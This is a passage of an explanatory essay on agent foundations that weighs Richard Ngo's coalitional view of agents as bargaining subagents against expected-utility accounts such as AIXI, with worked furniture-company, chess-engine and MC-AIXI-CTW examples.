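# Whether every agent is made of cooperating subagents, and where the decomposition ends

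## What is being claimed about agents and subagents

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers call a system an agent when its beliefs and aims usefully explain what it does. A person is the standard example, and most people would also count a company, but a thermostat is a doubtful case. Theorists still dispute the exact definition, and part of the dispute is about what agents have inside them.

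Some agents have parts that are themselves agents, called subagents. A furniture company, for example, has a sales department and a finance department, each with its own aims, and each department consists of people. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described the human mind as a society of much simpler agents. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposes that agents in general consist of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that those subagents consist of subagents in turn. His proposal is called coalitional agency. Taken literally, it implies a decomposition that never ends, and critics doubt that it then describes agents at all.

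### Beliefs and goals

The older account needs only one decision-maker. Suppose the furniture company has designed a chair and must either launch it now or test it for three more months. Demand will turn out strong or weak, and the company puts the chance of strong demand at 0.6. It also has a number, a utility, for how good each result would be. Launching is worth 100 if demand is strong and −50 if it is weak. Testing first is worth 50 if demand is strong, because a competitor takes some of the sales, and 20 if it is weak, because the tests lead to a cheaper chair. So:

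- Launch now: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40
- Test first: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38

Launching comes out slightly ahead, so the company launches. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. The absolute size of the utilities doesn't matter, because doubling them all or adding ten to each would leave the company's choice unchanged.

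The defining feature of this account is that it keeps beliefs and goals separate, so either can change alone. Launching is the better choice only while the chance of strong demand stays above 7/12, or about 0.583. If a market survey lowers that chance to 0.55, the company should wait (32.5 for launching against 36.5 for waiting), even though its goals are the same. If instead the owners come to dread a flop more and value it at −60, waiting is again better (36 against 38), with no change in what they believe about the market.

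This calculation doesn't involve departments, and a sole trader could do it alone. Whether a firm has a finance department is a fact about how the calculation gets done, so the belief-and-goal account doesn't need to mention it.

AIXI is the extreme case of this account. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it as an ideal agent, and no computer can run it. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It discards the ones that conflict with its experience so far, then acts to maximise expected reward over the weighted mixture that remains. If AIXI ran the furniture company, it would consider every computable way the market for chairs might work, and it would not need the sales department's advice. Its admirers treat it as the standard for measuring real agents. The central thesis of the essay sequence *AIXI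 Agent foundations* is that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for the field.

### Coalitions

Inside the company, the sales staff talk to customers all day and put the chance of strong demand at 0.8. The finance staff have seen chairs fail before and put it at 0.5. Even if both departments assign the same utilities to the outcomes, they disagree about whether to launch. Sales calculates an expected utility of 70 for launching and 44 for waiting, while finance calculates 25 and 35. In practice they would also disagree about the utilities, since the sales staff earn commission and the finance director has to answer for the losses. They argue for a week and settle on launching in two cities with a cap on spending.

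Perhaps nobody at the company ever believed the chance was 0.6. An outsider could try to find a single probability and a single set of utilities that fit what the company did. The coalitional account instead explains the company's actions by its departments and the bargain between them. A coalition here is a set of agents that have found a way to act together while keeping aims of their own, and conflict among them is normal.

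Ngo wants a scale-free theory of agency, one that describes agents in the same terms at every level. In such a theory, a finance department is a coalition of accountants, a company is a coalition of departments, and a trade association is a coalition of companies. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he believes the principles of agency are scale-free, and he infers that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI safety. His examples in an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, range from himself, as a coalition that respects the wishes of his younger selves, to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

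One part of an accountant in the finance department might want to finish the quarterly figures tonight while another part wants to go home, so perhaps she is a coalition too. But if "agent" just means "cooperating subagents", the part that wants to go home must have subagents, and so must each of those. The resulting problem is a regress, a series in which every step requires another of the same kind.

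Definitions that refer to themselves usually avoid a regress by including a base case, something that qualifies without further steps. For example, a company could define a "unit" in its organisation chart as either anyone on the payroll or any group of units under a common head. The payroll clause is the base case. Without it, the rest would still read like a definition, but no one could use it to work out whether anything is a unit. For agents, the open question is what the base case could be, and whether there has to be one.

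### How the argument began

The present argument began with remarks by Ngo at a conference. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, responded in a long comment on the online forum LessWrong. He called the event "the CMU agent foundations conference" and gave no year, but he almost certainly meant the 2025 one, because other comments he posted around the same time discuss a language model's attempts to play Pokémon, a talking point in early 2025. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* announced a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for March 3–7, 2025, with 30 to 40 attendees. An earlier conference took place in 2023, and *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) advertised a third for March 2–6, 2026.

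At Ngo's request, Wyeth posted his objection under Ngo's essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. Ngo uses "Bayesianism" there to mean the view that ideal reasoning consists in assigning probabilities to propositions and updating them on evidence by Bayes' rule. He objects that serious thinking uses whole models of the world, each true to some degree, and that a list of propositions marked true or false is a poor substitute. The essay is mostly about this view of reasoning and does not define agents as coalitions, but it is connected to the topic because the probabilities Ngo criticizes are the "belief" half of the belief-and-goal account.

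Wyeth wrote that he knew of no written version of the claims he was answering, so he tried to state them in a way Ngo would accept. By his summary, Ngo holds that theorists should redefine agency as cooperation among subagents, because an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, especially those where it must invent new concepts. Ngo concludes that AIXI is irrelevant to understanding agency. Wyeth replied that the definition, taken literally, makes agents infinitely decomposable, and that some perfectly good agents, such as simple chess programs, have no subagents.

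He was partly mistaken about the written record. *Coalitional agency* was online by August 12, 2024, when a comment linked to it. It already treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with one another, but it is much more cautious than the view Wyeth summarised. In it, Ngo hopes to characterise agency in a way that makes coalitional agents the most "natural" type. Agents that pursue only one simple goal would then be a special case that arises when the coalition breaks down badly. He also admits that one of his assumptions, that subagents have some awareness of their own situation, becomes less plausible for lower-level subagents. The essay contains neither the redefinition nor the dismissal of AIXI. The main evidence for those is Wyeth's summary and how Ngo replied to it.

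Ngo called Wyeth's guess about where the decomposition ends "a good rephrasing" and added that the lowest-level agents handle domains too simple to require many new concepts. He did not address Wyeth's examples from biology and machine learning because he thought his and Wyeth's intuitions differed too much to resolve in text. He also conceded that coalitional agency is currently a philosophical hypothesis that needs far more mathematics before it can be a meaningful theory.

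Later in the thread, Wyeth asked whether Ngo was making only a structural claim, that agents contain coalitions which manage to act approximately like belief-and-goal agents. If so, Wyeth said, he found the model pretty plausible. In the furniture company, the departments would haggle and the company as a whole would still behave much as the arithmetic prescribes. Ngo said no. He thinks nobody yet knows what it means to act approximately like a belief-and-goal agent in realistic conditions, because such agents, as theorists now describe them, cannot learn new concepts. If he had said yes, the two accounts would have been compatible, since one would describe an agent's internal structure and the other its behaviour.

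Wyeth later wrote in an update that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence, but still not convinced that coalitional agency is the right direction. The wider argument was still going in February 2026, when he published the essay *We are confused about agency*. In it, he questions whether the title, a common refrain among researchers in the field, is true.

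### Three different claims

The slogan "agents are made of subagents" can express any of these:

1. Every agent has subagents.
2. The word "agent" means "cooperating subagents".
3. The definition of an agent as cooperating subagents works only if there are expected utility maximisers at the bottom.

The claim that every agent has subagents is a claim about the world, like "every furniture company has an accountant". A single furniture company without an accountant would refute the claim about accountants. Even if that claim were true, it would not follow that having an accountant is what makes something a company.

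The definition is a proposal about how to use a word, so a counterexample to the claim that every agent has subagents does not refute it. The furniture company could hand its online shop to a program with one table of probabilities, one utility for each outcome, and a loop that picks the price with the highest expected utility. If nothing inside the program is an agent, it refutes the claim. A defender of the definition can consistently reply that the program is therefore not an agent, but this makes "every agent has subagents" true by stipulation rather than a discovery. The program's beliefs and aims also explain its prices well, which was the reason for calling things agents in the first place. The defender has to show that the new use of the word has benefits elsewhere that make up for excluding such programs. Defining agents by their insides is not odd in principle. *Agency in Humans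 and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, also uses "agent" for a system with a certain kind of internal architecture.

The claim about where the decomposition ends is conditional, and a person can accept it without finding the definition useful. Wyeth comes close to this position. He doubts that the definition picks out anything like agency without a base case, and thinks it would have a reasonable chance of doing so if the base case were simple expected utility maximisers, combined through cooperation. But he still rejects the result as an account of agents in general.

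That claim contains two ideas, that the decomposition needs a bottom and that the bottom must consist of expected utility maximisers. The furniture company's storeroom might follow a standing rule to order timber when fewer than twenty planks remain. One can describe the rule as a tiny maximiser, with utility 1 if there is timber tomorrow and 0 if there isn't, or just call it a rule. Someone who puts rules like this at the bottom accepts a base case but may well reject describing it in terms of utility. Ngo is open to the utility description for subagents of very narrow scope.

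Stated without qualification, the claims contradict each other, because if the agents at the bottom have no subagents, then not every agent has subagents. So the position Ngo defends in his reply has to be weaker. It amounts to saying that an agent is either something quite simple or a coalition of agents, and that any agent whose work depends on forming new concepts is a coalition. Someone could still claim that every agent has subagents by denying that there is a bottom, but would then have to accept an infinite regress.

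Wyeth accepts that many agents usefully include subagents, particularly if limited heuristics and models count as subagents. But for Ngo's view to hold, Wyeth argues, subagents must be large enough, relative to the whole agent, to be seen as negotiators with distinct objectives whose compromise decides what the agent does. The finance department meets that standard, but its spreadsheet does not. If the standard were loosened enough to include the spreadsheet, "every agent has subagents" would be much easier to defend, mostly because the claim would then have little content.

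## The case that every agent is a coalition of subagents

Ngo states the view most fully in an essay from March 2025, where he says that subagents consist of subsubagents, "and so on". He credits the broad idea to Minsky and hopes to add the mathematics, but he warns that the essay is a rough sketch and that parts of it may not make sense yet. He argues for the view in that essay, in *Coalitional agency* and in his reply to Wyeth. These arguments differ in how close they could come to showing that the view holds for every agent.

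### Why a mind would have subagents

One of his reasons is that parts of a mind, people, companies and countries seem to him to work in similar ways, which is also why he hopes for a scale-free theory. A commenter on *Coalitional agency* offered the Persian and Roman empires as further examples, since both respected the religions and customs of the peoples they absorbed, or at least of those who surrendered.

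The argument assumes that the similarities are real and that one principle produces them. Companies and empires consist of people, so it is unsurprising that both depend on bargaining. It is harder to extend the argument from groups of people to a single mind. For this step, Ngo relies mostly on how difficult it is to describe a person's inner conflicts without treating each side as somewhat aware of its situation. If he is right, there is no privileged level of abstraction at which to locate agency, as *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out for minds with agentic subsystems.

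Ngo also argues from inner conflict. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal of the same agent, so any goal that can learn from experience will develop strategies to avoid or win such conflicts. Someone who wants to run before work puts her alarm clock across the room in the evening, because she knows that at six she will want to stay in bed. Game theory describes moves like this well, but as moves between agents. Ngo concludes that a theory of agency should treat the goals inside a mind as agents too.

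Ngo directs this argument at active inference, a theory from neuroscience that he otherwise admires. In active inference, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true, and a goal is a prediction too rigid to revise. Someone who firmly "expects" to be holding a cup will reach for one. This makes beliefs and goals the same kind of thing, which Ngo counts as an advance on the belief-and-goal account. But in this theory the parts of an agent cooperate with each other, and the agent behaves strategically only towards outsiders, so the theory makes one level special.

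The argument depends heavily on the goals being able to learn. A goal that a programmer writes into a chess program as a fixed scoring rule doesn't learn and has no strategy against other rules. The argument makes it plausible that goals which adapt separately will behave like rivals, but it doesn't show how many agents have such goals.

Ngo's argument about concepts begins with a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. He becomes smarter and realises that there are no souls, heaven or hell. If his goal were completely fixed, he would have to keep acting on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists, and keep much of his old picture of the world to do so. It would be more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. The belief-and-goal account can easily handle a new probability, such as the one from the furniture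 company's market survey, but it has no obvious rule for an agent whose utilities refer to things it no longer believes in.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo proposes that an agent's goals settle such cases by bargaining. One of these goals is a higher-level goal of making the whole set more systematic, and the agent's later goals are whatever the bargaining goals agree on. He assumes that outside incentives affect the bargaining without dominating it. A crude early goal can keep its influence among much cleverer ones if it secured an agreement before they developed.

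Nobody enforces these agreements, which Ngo recognises as a problem. Keeping an old commitment may require a later self to give up a lot, and the earlier self was usually not smart enough to predict whether the later one would keep it. His tentative answer is that an agent who breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Even if this answer works, the example of the medieval believer shows only that an agent must be able to revise its goals, and a single revision rule could do this without any bargaining.

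Ngo's reply to Wyeth gives a reason to prefer negotiators. Suppose a planning subagent proposes a clever, convoluted plan. Another subagent can't criticise the plan in the planner's own terms, but it predicts failure from its rules of thumb, and Ngo wants that objection to count. In the furniture company, the finance director might read a launch plan full of marketing concepts she can't assess, and know only that the last four plans like it lost money. The company could force everyone to use one vocabulary, but Ngo expects the result to be like a merger of political factions, in which the merged body ignores something that one faction thought important.

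Ngo allows an exception for agents that plan extremely well. The chess program Stockfish plays moves that violate normal chess intuition because it has calculated enough lines to confirm that they work. An agent that could plan that precisely in the real world would no longer need rules of thumb. Ngo thinks AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents converge at this limit, which he places well past superintelligence. The argument therefore covers agents of limited ability facing hard problems, a very large class that excludes thermostat-like agents with easy jobs.

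A different objection, from a commenter on the March 2025 essay, is that a single agent could choose to listen to other agents, or to any computation it finds useful, and behave as their coalition would want. It would then benefit from the finance director's warning without being built as a coalition.

### Markets, auctions and votes

If a mind consists of subagents, they need some way to make decisions. The textbook answer, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is that they should merge into one agent that maximises the expected value of a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo rejects this as too inflexible. In his account, the subagents can't foresee every decision they will face, so they bargain over a procedure for making decisions instead of settling the outcomes in advance. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following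 it honestly.

Simple averaging fails that test. The sales department's 0.8 and the finance department's 0.5 average to 0.65, which is high enough for the company to launch the chair. Finance thinks this is a mistake and could report 0.3 instead, which would lower the average to 0.55 and make the company wait. Sales can anticipate this and report 1.0, and after a few rounds neither report contains much information about the chair.

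Ngo's design replaces averaging with a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for actions and a vote for values. He gives no worked example, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

The departments have to vote first, since they can't score a plan until they agree on what counts as success. A market can't settle this, because no later event will reveal whose values were correct. Ngo favours random ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for a "parliament" of moral views. Every voter names a favourite option, and a lottery picks each option with probability equal to its share of the votes.

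Suppose sales has 40% of the votes and wants to count only chairs sold, while finance has 60% and wants to count only losses avoided. Each rates its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, so sales can expect 0.4 from the lottery and finance 0.6. Suppose both also rate the mixed scoring table from the earlier example, in which a launch scores 100 or −50, at 0.7. Both gain by switching their votes to it, because it then wins for certain. Ngo suggests treating the result of the vote as a probability distribution over outcomes and measuring how far each plan diverges from it, but a table of points makes the arithmetic simpler. One weakness, which Ngo admits, is that voters who expect to bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions, because they then receive more concessions.

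Next comes the market. The departments trade a share that pays 1 if demand turns out strong. Sales will buy at any price below 0.8 and finance will sell at any price above 0.5, so the price settles in between, depending on how much each can stake. Say sales has a budget of 100 and finance has 200, and each bets so as to maximise the expected logarithm of its budget, a common rule for gamblers who want to avoid ruin. The price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by budget:

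(100 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.5) / 300 = 0.6

This is the probability the company appeared to be using all along, although neither department believes it. If demand is strong, sales ends up with about 133 and finance with 167, and the same disagreement next year would produce a price of 0.63. If demand is weak, they end up with 50 and 250, and next year's price would be 0.55. Lying would now also cost finance money, because it would have to sell shares for less than it thinks they are worth. Finance might still lie if stopping the launch mattered enough to it.

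Ngo finds support for the market in Andrew Critch's work on negotiable reinforcement learning. In Critch's framework, agents who join forces should bet their influence on their disagreements about the future, so that power goes to whoever predicts correctly. Under the betting rule above, the budgets change exactly as Bayes' rule would change the weights on two competing hypotheses, so for one clear question about chairs, the market is equivalent to a Bayesian reasoner. Ngo hopes the market will let subagents specialise. One can choose to trade only on questions it understands, and another can profit from spotting prices that contradict each other.

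The market doesn't choose the action, because a trader can profit by predicting any part of a complicated plan, but making the plan happen requires control of every part. A launch, for example, needs the adverts, the stock and the delivery vans in the same week. Ngo therefore suggests that subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect whatever it scores, an idea he takes from Abram Demski and colleagues. Suppose sales expects a launch to score 70, and finance expects testing to score 35. Sales wins with a bid of 36 and launches the chair. After subtracting its bid, sales gains 64 if demand is strong and loses 86 if demand is weak, so a department that habitually oversells its plans will have less and less to bid with.

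However, the auction can lead to a choice that the market's forecast doesn't support. Sales based its bid on its own forecast of 0.8. At the market's forecast of 0.6, launching is only slightly better than testing. At 0.55 it would be worse, but sales would still win the auction and launch. Auctions favour optimistic bidders, whose losses come only after the decision. Ngo's sketch doesn't specify how the market's prices should affect the bids, and he describes the auction as a hunch.

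Ngo also notes that a decision procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own, since it only turns the members' beliefs and goals into a decision. His solution, the coalitional agency hypothesis, is a conjecture that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would in many cases arrive at something like this design. One could then call the market's prices the coalition's beliefs and the result of the vote its goals. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, and Ngo calls the work "vague and tentative".

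### The same kind of object at every level

The conjecture matters more in light of a requirement from Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an edited conversation with Anthropic's language model Claude, he argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, and that such a theory must have the same type of object at every level. His example of a failure is a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. A contract is not an agent and can't be a member of anything larger, so the theory works for only one level.

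Ngo's design passes this test if his conjecture is true. The process would then give the furniture company a probability and a scoring table, so the company could trade and vote in a trade association just as the sales department does inside the company. Without the conjecture, the company is a procedure, which is close to a contract.

Kulveit also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals, and to describe conflicts between levels, such as when a company gains agency at its employees' expense. He thinks Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of agents and their environments, suit actions better than goals. Like Ngo, he finds active inference promising, because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs.

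Kulveit says one can often see agents composed of other agents, but he doesn't claim that every agent has subagents. He is interested in systems where it helps to describe at least two layers as agents. His test for a layer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether beliefs and aims help to explain it. A corporation passes, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes the difference.

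Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, responded with a toy model of that difference. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A player counts as having intent if some set of beliefs and utilities would make the player's choice the single best one. Suppose both players flip. The first might want to match the second, and believe that the second would anticipate a fixed choice of heads or tails and choose the opposite. A fixed choice would then never match, while flipping would match half the time, so flipping is the single best choice. The same reasoning applies to the second player with the roles swapped.

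The pair is different. Between them they produce heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails with probability ¼ each, and as a pair they could have picked any of the four outright. Whatever utilities *u* one gives the pair, flipping is worth

[*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)] / 4

and an average is never higher than the best of the four. Flipping therefore can't be the pair's single best choice. Both players have intent and the pair has none, so a group of agents doesn't automatically form a larger agent. The model doesn't address whether each player has subagents.

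Most of the mathematics that Kulveit asked for has not been written. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) makes a start with a model in which agents split into any number of subagents. No title in Kulveit's list of posts, which runs to May 2026, announces a formal theory of hierarchical agency, and he still recommends his 2024 essay and Ngo's March 2025 essay on the subject.

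### Well-foundedness

Ngo thinks the coalitional view also shows what is wrong with judging agents only by their coherence, the degree to which they act as if they had consistent beliefs and goals. North Korea is extremely coherent, since the whole government follows one man and the whole society follows the government. But people still disagree privately or within their families, and the state has to maintain an enormous apparatus to keep that disagreement from spreading into public life. A theory based only on the country's outward behaviour would leave out both the disagreement and the apparatus.

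He therefore proposes a second standard, well-foundedness. An agent is well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents don't cause conflicts inside those subagents. In a well-founded company, two executives can fight over strategy while the employees keep doing their jobs.

Ngo illustrates the idea with two invented countries. In Holistan, the east and the west are enemies, but each is internally united. They may fight a war, but afterwards they can sign a treaty or split into two countries, with neighbours still on good terms. In Fractistan, the hostile groups live side by side in every town. A civil war with clear fronts is less likely there, but each street has its own power struggle, and a national peace deal leaves everyone living among former enemies. Both countries are incoherent, but Holistan is much better founded.

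The term "well-founded" comes from set theory, where a relation is well-founded if every chain of steps down it ends. Sets are well-founded in the usual theory because a set's members, their members and so on always run out. Ngo calls his analogy "somewhat tenuous", and his version is a matter of degree. An agent's decomposition can end without the agent being well-founded in Ngo's sense, and the reverse is also possible. A company with three levels of staff and nothing below them has a decomposition that ends, but a boardroom feud that splits every department makes it badly founded in his sense. An agent with endless levels of subagents could be perfectly well-founded if its only conflict were between the two largest.

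Neutrality also has exceptions as a standard for healthy agents. One commenter observed that employees should take sides if their manager is embezzling, and that the rest of the body should not stay neutral when a virus takes over some of its cells.

### Cells, colonies and computers

Biologists have reached similar views by a different route, and some make claims that sound broader than Ngo's. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, wrote in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) that all known cognitive agents are collective intelligences and that no indivisible being has a mind. His reason is that we all consist of parts, and he adds that in living things the parts are "themselves agents in important ways". He therefore claims that all known cognitive agents have parts, but only says that those parts are agents in the case of living things. His reasoning would make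 a chess program a collective because it has parts, but it wouldn't show that any of those parts are agents.

*Bioelectric networks* (2023) illustrates the biological claim with a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Skin cells touched the lever and gut cells received the reward. No cell had both experiences, so the memory linking them must belong to the whole rat. The example shows that a collective can know something none of its members knows, but not that the members are agents. If anything, it is a good reason to explain the rat's behaviour at the level of the rat.

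Levin counts the cells in a body as agents because their ancestors were free-living organisms and they still solve problems of their own. According to *Collective intelligence* (2024), each level of a living body solves problems in its own domain, and higher levels steer lower ones by changing which options are easy for them, without controlling every detail. This is closer to management than to negotiation. Ngo's coalitions need members whose competing aims decide what the whole does, and a cell that competently regulates its own chemistry may have no influence on whether the rat presses the lever.

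In *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023) find similar collective processes in insect colonies, multicellular organisms, brains, small groups of people, cultures and whole species. If these processes explain intelligence at every level, they ask, what is left for the term "individual intelligence" to describe? Slime moulds are one of their better examples. The cells live and reproduce separately for part of their lives, then unrelated cells gather into something like a single organism, in which many stop reproducing.

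Falandays and colleagues say that intelligence is collective "all the way down", which sounds literal. But they also write that a closer look at an apparent individual "may" reveal collective dynamics, and their conditions for a collective are modest:

- a group of individuals
- some way for them to interact
- self-organisation of the group as a result
- behaviour that is adaptive for the group

None of this requires the individuals to be intelligent, have goals, or even cooperate. Some locust swarms move together partly because the locusts behind are trying to eat the ones in front. Neurons could satisfy every condition without being agents. The article therefore supports a universal claim about collectives, but it doesn't show that their members are agents, as "every agent has subagents" requires.

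Michael Timothy Bennett's *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) explains what a system might gain from having agents at its lower levels. He describes systems as stacks of layers, such as cells, organs and organism, or chip, programming language and AI model. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses data and energy to adapt. Under his theorem, the Law of the Stack, a layer can adapt only within the freedom that the layer below leaves open. If the furniture company's storeroom can order only pine, head office can't respond to a fashion for oak, however clever its managers are.

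Bennett also says that parts form a collective when the sets of policies each can accept overlap. If sales can accept a launch in May, June or July and finance can accept July or August, the company can launch in July. If the owners then forbid sales from working in July, no shared policy remains. Sales may continue alone, and Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop acting as part of the body and grow independently.

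Bennett doesn't think that every intelligent system is made of parts with their own goals. A cell pursues goals at its own scale, but a graphics chip removed from a computing cluster pursues none. Most current AI systems adapt only in their upper layers, which Bennett thinks makes them less efficient than living things, though he doesn't deny that they are intelligent. The theorem requires freedom in the lower layers, but it doesn't require those layers to have goals. One of Bennett's examples is a reconfigurable chip, which lets a system adapt at the hardware level whether or not the chip has goals.

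## The case that some agents have no subagents

Wyeth offers a basic chess engine and a learning program called MC-AIXI-CTW as counterexamples to the claim that every agent has subagents. In both, he says, the goal is neatly separate from the beliefs and no part is an agent. He also argues that when an agent does contain subagents, if they cooperate closely enough, one can ignore them and still predict what the whole will do.

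### A chess engine

The simplest chess engines have two components. One is a handwritten evaluation function, which scores any position. The other is a search, which tries out moves and checks the scores of the positions they lead to.

Take an evaluation function that counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts Black's total from White's. It also adds a tenth of a point for each legal move that White has more than Black, or subtracts a tenth for each one fewer. The engine plays White, both sides have the same pieces, and it looks two moves ahead, one by each side. To keep the example small, suppose White has only three moves and Black has three replies to each. The engine scores the nine positions that could result:

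| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a defended pawn | −8.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −8.3 |
| Knight takes a defended bishop | −0.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Rook takes an undefended pawn | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In the first two rows, reply 1 is the recapture. The engine assumes that Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so it keeps only the lowest score in each row. It then plays the move with the highest of these, and the rook takes the pawn. This is minimax search. If E(*m*, *r*) is the evaluation after White's move *m* and Black's reply *r*, then

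best move = arg max over *m* of [ min over *r* of E(*m*, *r*) ]

A deeper search works the same way. The engine starts from the last positions and works back, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move (a MIN node) and the highest wherever White is to move (a MAX node).

The engine's one belief is that Black will find the best reply, and its goal is a high score. A programmer can change either without changing the other, as with the furniture company's forecast and its utilities. If the engine expects Black to reply at random, it should average each row instead. The knight's capture then averages 1.9, the rook's about 1.2 and the queen's about −1.9, so the knight takes the bishop. If the engine keeps its original belief but counts a bishop as 5 points, the knight's capture is worth at least 1.8, and the knight again takes the bishop.

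### A program that learns its games

The chess engine's programmer supplied all its information about chess, but Wyeth's second example starts without the rules. AIXI itself can't run on any computer, but *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009) describes a scaled-down version that runs on a workstation. The program sends an action to a game and receives an observation and a reward, all coded as bits. Its only information is the record of these exchanges.

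Its beliefs are a mixture of simple models called prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit from the last few. For example, a tree might predict that after a 1 followed by a 0, the next bit will be 1 with probability 0.3. The program learns these probabilities by counting. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in some context, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1), so one zero and three ones give 0.7.

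The program doesn't know which tree suits a game, so it uses every tree up to a maximum depth and gives the smaller ones more weight at the start. It then adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose only two trees mattered. Tree A has weight 0.8 and gives the next bit a 0.5 chance of being 1, while tree B has weight 0.2 and gives it 0.9. The program's forecast is

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

If the bit turns out to be 1, A's weight falls to about 0.69 and B's rises to 0.31.

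The number of trees is enormous, but a method called context tree weighting (the "CTW" in the name) makes it unnecessary to go through them one at a time. The program keeps counts for each possible run of recent bits, arranged as the nodes of one large tree. At each node it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back:

P(node) = ½ × P(counts at this node) + ½ × P(child 0) × P(child 1)

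Each P is the probability of the bits that followed that context. The value at the top equals the weighted sum over all the small trees. With a memory of five bits, 63 nodes are enough to compute the sum over 458,330 trees. The program's memory ranged from 32 to 96 bits. The program keeps one of these structures for each bit it has to predict.

The program chooses an action by simulating possible futures, which is the "Monte Carlo" part:

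1. Starting from the present, it picks actions that did well in earlier simulations or that it has rarely tried.
2. After each action, it draws an observation and a reward at random from its own forecast.
3. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, it acts at random until it has looked far enough ahead, between 2 and 12 moves depending on the game.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action along the way.

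In the first step, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln N / *n*)

with the average rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N is how often the simulations have reached the situation, *n* is how often they have tried the action there, and C sets how much the program experiments. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it takes the action with the best average.

The program's goal is to maximise the total reward over the moves it looks ahead. The reward comes from the game, and the program has to learn what earns it, just as it learns everything else. Its goal is separate from its beliefs in the sense that nothing it learns changes the instruction to maximise the total.

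Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small games:

| Game | Moves of experience | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze with no useful observations | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger behind one door, gold behind the other | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| The same, but the player must stand up first | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid with a hidden position | 25,000 | 0.24 |
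| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable habit | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

These are good scores. A win at tic-tac-toe is worth 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The poker opponent played an optimal strategy, which limited the program to an average of at most 1/18 (about 0.056) per round. Veness and colleagues report that, with enough experience and simulation, the program approached the best possible play in all eight games. It also matched or beat two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ.

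Most of the achievement came from learning to predict. When the researchers replaced the planner with a cruder one that compared only first moves, the scores barely changed in most of the games. The exception was the tiger game that begins with the player sitting down, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that game, the player can listen for the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing, so it has to plan a sequence of moves.

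In another test, the program played a version of Pacman in which it could sense only nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, and a rough smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors.

Wyeth says MC-AIXI-CTW learns a wide variety of games from scratch with minimal tuning. It did learn without being given the rules, but Veness and colleagues chose its memory length, planning distance and rate of random exploration separately for most games. They also thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. Later programs have learned far harder games, but an agent can be weak and still have no subagents.

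The weakness matters more for Ngo's narrower claim, that any agent whose work depends on forming new concepts is a coalition. Wyeth asks how that claim could explain MC-AIXI-CTW's flexibility. Ngo could answer that the program forms no new concepts, because it can only use patterns in recent bits. Each move in Pacman takes up 26 bits, so a 96-bit memory covers fewer than four moves. If "run from ghosts" is a concept, the program represents it only as predictions about the next few bits. MC-AIXI-CTW is therefore strong evidence against the claim that every agent has subagents, but only weak evidence against the narrower claim.

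### Whether the parts of these programs count

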